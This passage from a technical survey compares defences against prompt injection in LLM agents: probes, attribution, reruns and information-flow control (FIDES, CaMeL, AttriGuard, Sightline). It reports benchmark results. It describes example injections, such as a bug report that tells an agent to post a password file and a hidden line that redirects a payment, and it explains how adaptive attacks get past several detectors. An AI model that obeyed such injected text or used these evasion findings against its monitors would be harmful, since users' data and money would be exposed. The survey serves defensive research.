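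Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Half were designed so that untrusted text would influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of these 200 scenarios and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. Their version of FIDES flagged 108 of the first group and 106 of the second, so it barely distinguished between them.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. FIDES restricts possible flows and isn't designed to identify actual influence, so false alarms are expected. Its misses are harder to explain, but 40 of the 92 came from four frameworks in which it raised no alarms at all, which suggests that the test setup didn't connect it to them properly. NeuroTaint's reported false-alarm rate may also be understated. It normally flags a match in meaning at a similarity of 0.60, but the policies for safe control scenarios used a threshold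 of 0.95, which makes false alarms less likely in the cases that test for them. The researchers also based the correct answers on how they designed each scenario, without measuring whether the text changed the agent's behavior.

### IFC in agent products

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the IFC system FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's software for building agents. By default, the feature hides untrusted tool results from the main model. Developers can turn this off and rely on the policy checks alone.

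In the announcement's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker's report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. Even if the agent obeys and reads the file, the "secret" label prevents it from posting the comment without the user's approval.

GitHub has added experimental support for information-flow control to Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the command line. Developers have to turn it on, and it covers only some tools. GitHub's server for connecting agents to its site can also label files and bug reports from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is simple to apply but coarse, because an employee could copy a stranger's bug report into a private repository, where it would count as trusted.

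Another gap is that Agent Framework treats a tool's results as trusted and public by default. If a developer forgets to label them, an injection in them would pass the integrity checks. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabeled results should count as untrusted instead.

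## How do internal signals and information-flow control compare, and can they be combined?

Internal signals estimate what influenced an agent, whereas information-flow control (IFC) restricts what can influence it. IFC stops every attack that its labels and policies cover, but it blocks more legitimate actions than checks based on internal signals do. Those checks miss some attacks, and an attacker can search for the ones they miss. Using a signal only as an extra check alongside IFC preserves IFC's guarantee, but using it to remove labels so that more actions can go ahead usually makes the guarantee only as reliable as the signal.

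| Approach | What it measures or guarantees | Access needed | Added cost | Typical error | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether hidden states resemble those from labeled attacks | Hidden states of the agent's model, or of an open model that reads its transcript | Very little | False alarms on harmless text that resembles an attack | None until an alarm triggers something |
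| Internal attribution | How much an output draws on each passage | Attention weights or gradients | From one extra run of the model to several dozen | High scores for text that the model read but did not use | None if it only informs an investigation |
| Patching and fixed edits | Whether changing a hidden state changes the action | Ability to read and change hidden states | A matched second run for patching, very little for a fixed edit | Edits that change more than intended, or that work for only one source of text | Usually small for fixed edits |
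| Reruns | Whether the action depends on the untrusted text | Ability to query the model, and sometimes its token probabilities | About twice the tokens for AttriGuard | Misses influence that survives in copies or notes, and flags legitimate lookups | About 3% lost on average for AttriGuard, more on long tasks |
| IFC | A guarantee that data with a forbidden label can't reach a restricted action | Control of the software around the model, with labels and policies for its tools | Little for label checks alone, 4 to 11 times the input tokens for CaMeL | Blocks legitimate actions, and lets attacks through if a label or policy is wrong | Often large, about 20 percentage points for CaMeL |

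Access to the model often determines the choice. A company that rents a closed model can't patch its hidden states, but it can run the model twice or put label checks around it.

### CaMeL and AttriGuard on the same tasks

He et al., who developed AttriGuard, directly compared reruns and IFC on AgentDojo. They also tested IPIGuard, which plans tool calls in advance, as CaMeL does, but lets the agent use read-only tools at any time. The table gives the share of attack-free tasks completed, the average attack success rate (ASR) over four kinds of fixed attack, and the running time per task.

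| Defense | Tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tasks, Llama 3.3 70B | ASR, Gemini | ASR, Llama | Seconds, Gemini | Seconds, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 59.8% | 16.9% | 15.5% | 11 | 14 |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 57.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 103 | 52 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 54.4% | 0% | 0% | 32 | 41 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0% | 0% | 165 | 105 |

CaMeL and AttriGuard both stopped every attack, but CaMeL's task completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. He et al. report that CaMeL used about five times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Their detailed figures work out to about four times as many input tokens on Llama and nearly eleven times as many on Gemini.

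These utility figures are hard to interpret because the undefended Gemini agent often stopped to ask the user for the current time. IPIGuard's advance planning avoided this, so a defense could appear to improve the agent. Under attack, CaMeL completed 42.5% of tasks on Gemini and the undefended agent 42.7%, so CaMeL reduces utility there mostly when there is no attack. A competing team also chose CaMeL's setup, and Tallam and Miller report a much higher completion rate for CaMeL, 67%. AttriGuard's 0% is also uncertain, since the AgentSentry paper reports higher rates for it on other models.

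### How a small miss rate grows

A detector has a miss rate, which is an average over the attacks in some test set. If it misses a share m of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets past it is:

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 87% after 200. An attacker who can send emails for free can easily make 200 attempts.

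An attack succeeds only if it gets past the detector and the model obeys it. If the model obeys 5% of attempts and the detector misses 1% of those, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 9.5%. The 1% has to be the miss rate for attacks that the model obeys, and Gupta and Tembey found that some detectors do worse on those attacks.

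Independence is a generous assumption for the defender, because it treats each attempt as a random draw from the test set. Suppose the detector's 1% miss rate comes from one style of wording in a hundred that it never catches. An attacker who finds that style can use it every time, and the miss rate rises from 1% to 100%. (An attacker who keeps resending a text that the detector catches gains nothing, so repetition alone is not the danger.)

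An enforced rule doesn't have a miss rate in this sense. If the file is labeled correctly and the policy forbids payments after the agent reads it, the check blocks every attempt. For this reason, Costa and colleagues argue that critical uses such as banking and medicine need deterministic guarantees. But if a developer mistakenly labels the file as trusted, the check allows every payment the file causes until someone corrects the label. Such an error is easier to find and fix than a detector's misses, because a person can read the policy and the list of labels but can't list every text the detector would miss.

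### Attacks designed against the defenses

He et al. tested several defenses against an adaptive attacker. The attacking model received a description of the defense and feedback on its attempts, with up to 200 tries at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. The attack succeeded on a case if any attempt worked. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they compared defenses including MELON, the PIGuard classifier and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions.

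| Defense | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, up to 200 attempts | ASR, up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Three of these defenses stopped every fixed attack, so those results did not predict that MELON would fail in most cases and AttriGuard in few.

The last column also shows that assuming independent failures can be misleading. If AttriGuard's failures were independent, its ASR should have risen from 6.6% to about 16% with 500 attempts, but it did not rise. Half of the successful attacks needed no more than about six attempts. So the few cases where the attacker's goal looked like part of the user's task were easy to attack, and the attacks failed on the rest. With only 61 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%. The test also used AttriGuard's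 strongest level of rewriting, which reduces utility somewhat, and did not include CaMeL.

The evidence that probes withstand adaptive attacks is weaker than it looks. The exposure probes that Dong and colleagues trained kept AUROCs above 0.99 against injections that another model had rewritten until they compromised the agent. In a second test, the researchers added a sentence to the injection asking the model not to encode its awareness of the attack, and the AUROCs were 1.000 on Qwen3-8B and 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B. But the rewriting didn't reward lowering the probe's score, and the added sentence wasn't optimized to lower it. The results therefore don't show how well the probes detect injections optimized to evade them. Attackers can optimize inputs against monitors that read activations, as Qin and colleagues showed with their own breach probe.

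Fixed edits have the least encouraging result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that Yu and colleagues used to suppress injections did not help against adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it. The same approach had worked against ordinary Slack attacks on that model.

### Dropping labels that had no influence

The simplest form of IFC gives an output the labels of everything in the context, which is why opening one untrusted file also blocked the rent payment in the previous section. Security researchers call this buildup of unnecessary labels "label creep". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how to propagate labels through language models as an open problem and suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each source contributed.

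Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that the output needs. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, their method has four steps:

1. The model produces an output from the full context.
2. The software removes all untrusted documents and measures how much less likely the same output becomes.
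3. If the difference is small enough, the model produces a new output from the trusted documents alone.
4. The software returns the new output with the label "trusted". If the difference is too large, it keeps the original output and the label "untrusted".

The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. It is 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as the output becomes less likely. The method treats the untrusted documents as unnecessary if:

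perplexity(without them) − perplexity(with them) ≤ λ

The developer sets the tolerance λ. The table shows the results of the test for three payment calls, with λ set to 0.1. The probabilities for Alice and Mallory are the invented ones from the CausalArmor example, and those for the rent are similar invented values.

| Proposed call | Perplexity with the file | Perplexity without it | Difference | Label |
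|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the rent | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.01 | Trusted |
| Pay Alice | 1.05 | 2.86 | 1.81 | Untrusted |
| Pay Mallory | 1.11 | 8.17 | 7.06 | Untrusted |

The agent can now pay the rent, because the user's request contained all the payment details. It still can't pay Alice without an exception, because her number comes from the file. Permissive labels therefore unblock tasks that don't depend on the untrusted text, but they don't help with tasks that do.

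This test avoids two problems with reruns. It removes all untrusted documents together, so a second copy of the line about Mallory can't hide the effect of the first. Siddiqui and colleagues also treat the model's earlier outputs as labeled documents, so the test would also remove a note that the agent wrote after reading the file.

In tests on synthetic personal records, news articles and agent conversations, the method found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each dataset, and improved on the conservative label in at least half. In over 85% of cases in the agent conversations, its label was more permissive than that of a baseline that asked the model what it had used. These figures don't measure how many more tasks an agent would complete.

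Step 3 protects the guarantee because the model produces the new output without seeing any untrusted text, so that text can't influence what the output contains. If the test wrongly marks the file as unnecessary, the agent may give a worse answer, but it can't follow the hidden line. A small leak remains because the file affects the test result, which can affect whether the agent gets a trusted output. With two labels, the leak is at most one bit per call.

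### When the original output keeps a weaker label

The system could keep the original output and remove its "untrusted" label instead of generating a new output. This would avoid another run of the model, which may produce a different result, but any attribution error would become a gap in the guarantee.

Suppose the agent writes a 200-token email with payment details, and the hidden line has changed one digit of an account number. Without the file, the probability of that digit falls from 0.9 to 0.01, but averaged over 200 tokens, this raises perplexity only from 1.05 to about 1.07. The difference is well below the 0.1 threshold, so the test would mark the email as trusted even though it contains the attacker's digit. Generating a new output would have avoided this problem.

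In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the original output and try to limit how often such errors happen. For every attention head, their tool measures the average and peak attention from the output to each input, and that input's share of the attention to the whole prompt. A logistic regression trained on labeled examples then estimates whether the output used the input. Keeping the heads separate matters because some attend heavily to text that has no effect on the output.

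Xu and colleagues proved that, to first order, an input can affect the output only through attention to it. They also proved that low attention to an input doesn't guarantee that it had no effect. In one of their constructed examples, a head gives an input about two billionths of its attention, yet changing that input would flip the output. Since no attention threshold can rule out influence with certainty, they calibrate one to give a statistical guarantee.

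For instance, to miss at most 1% of true influences, a developer could draw one true influence from each of 999 groups of programs, sort their scores, and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. If a new program is like the old ones, the score of its true influence is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10/1,000.

On prompts from 2,103 groups of open-source programs, the tool missed about 1% of true influences and removed 44% to 66% of unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best rival method on each model removed 22% to 38%. When the researchers added two more copies of the same content, the tool's AUROC was at least 0.990, compared with 0.540 to 0.688 for deleting one copy at a time. The tool took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

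A related method, *GIF* (2026), measures information flow from the effect of small input changes on the output distribution. The tests by Xu and colleagues suggest that, like plain gradients, it works poorly when the model is confident.

The most relevant test replayed 120 tool-call turns from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo. With the permitted miss rate set at 5%, Sightline removed 50% of unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked any consequential call with an untrusted label still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. This is promising, but with only 34 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%, and the attacks were not optimized against Sightline. The replay didn't measure how many more tasks the agent could have finished.

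The calibration assumes that new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker has an incentive to make them different, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to attacks designed to evade the tool. Errors can also accumulate across steps. A conservative tracker never drops an untrusted label, but if each of three successive model calls independently drops it 5% of the time, the label reaches the final action only 86% of the time.

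### Extra checks on actions that IFC permits

A safer combination keeps the labels unchanged and uses the internal signal only to stop or question actions that IFC would allow. The agent acts only if both checks pass. If the signal misses an attack, the system is still as secure as it would be with IFC alone, but false alarms make the agent somewhat less useful.

Such a check is useful where policies are deliberately loose. In FIDES, for example, a policy that checks only the decision to pay would miss a hidden line that makes the quarantined model return Mallory's number. The main model receives only a variable name, so the probe has to read the quarantined model's hidden states. This might suit existing detectors, because the quarantined model answers one question about one block of text, which is closer to the tests of TaskTracker and BASIS than a long agent run is. None of the evaluations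 described here tested this arrangement, so how much it would add is unknown.

An influence score would suit the same check poorly because it would count the payment to Alice as suspicious for relying on the file. Ahad and colleagues found this error in their 24-case audit. A probe for injected instructions at least looks for something that a legitimate list of account numbers should not contain.

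Neither kind of check helps if the file lists Mallory's number as Alice's. The file contains no injected instruction for a probe to find, and the quarantined model works correctly. The system needs evidence about the number itself, such as confirmation from the user or a record of who wrote the entry. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, could justify less restrictive labels. Unlike an attention score, a signature doesn't depend on how the model processes the text.

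Internal signals could also make requests for approval more useful. A system that asks the user about every untrusted recipient could add a prominent warning when the probe's score is high. Skipping the request when the score is low would interrupt the user less often, but any attack the probe missed would go through unseen, which is the same weakness as removing a label.

A third use is auditing after the agent has acted. NeuroTaint, a tool by Cai and colleagues, adds an average of 0.25 seconds per run and about 457 tokens each time it uses a language model to check whether a source changed the agent's decision. An organization can run it alongside IFC without blocking legitimate work, and use its findings to correct a label or tighten a policy before the next attempt.
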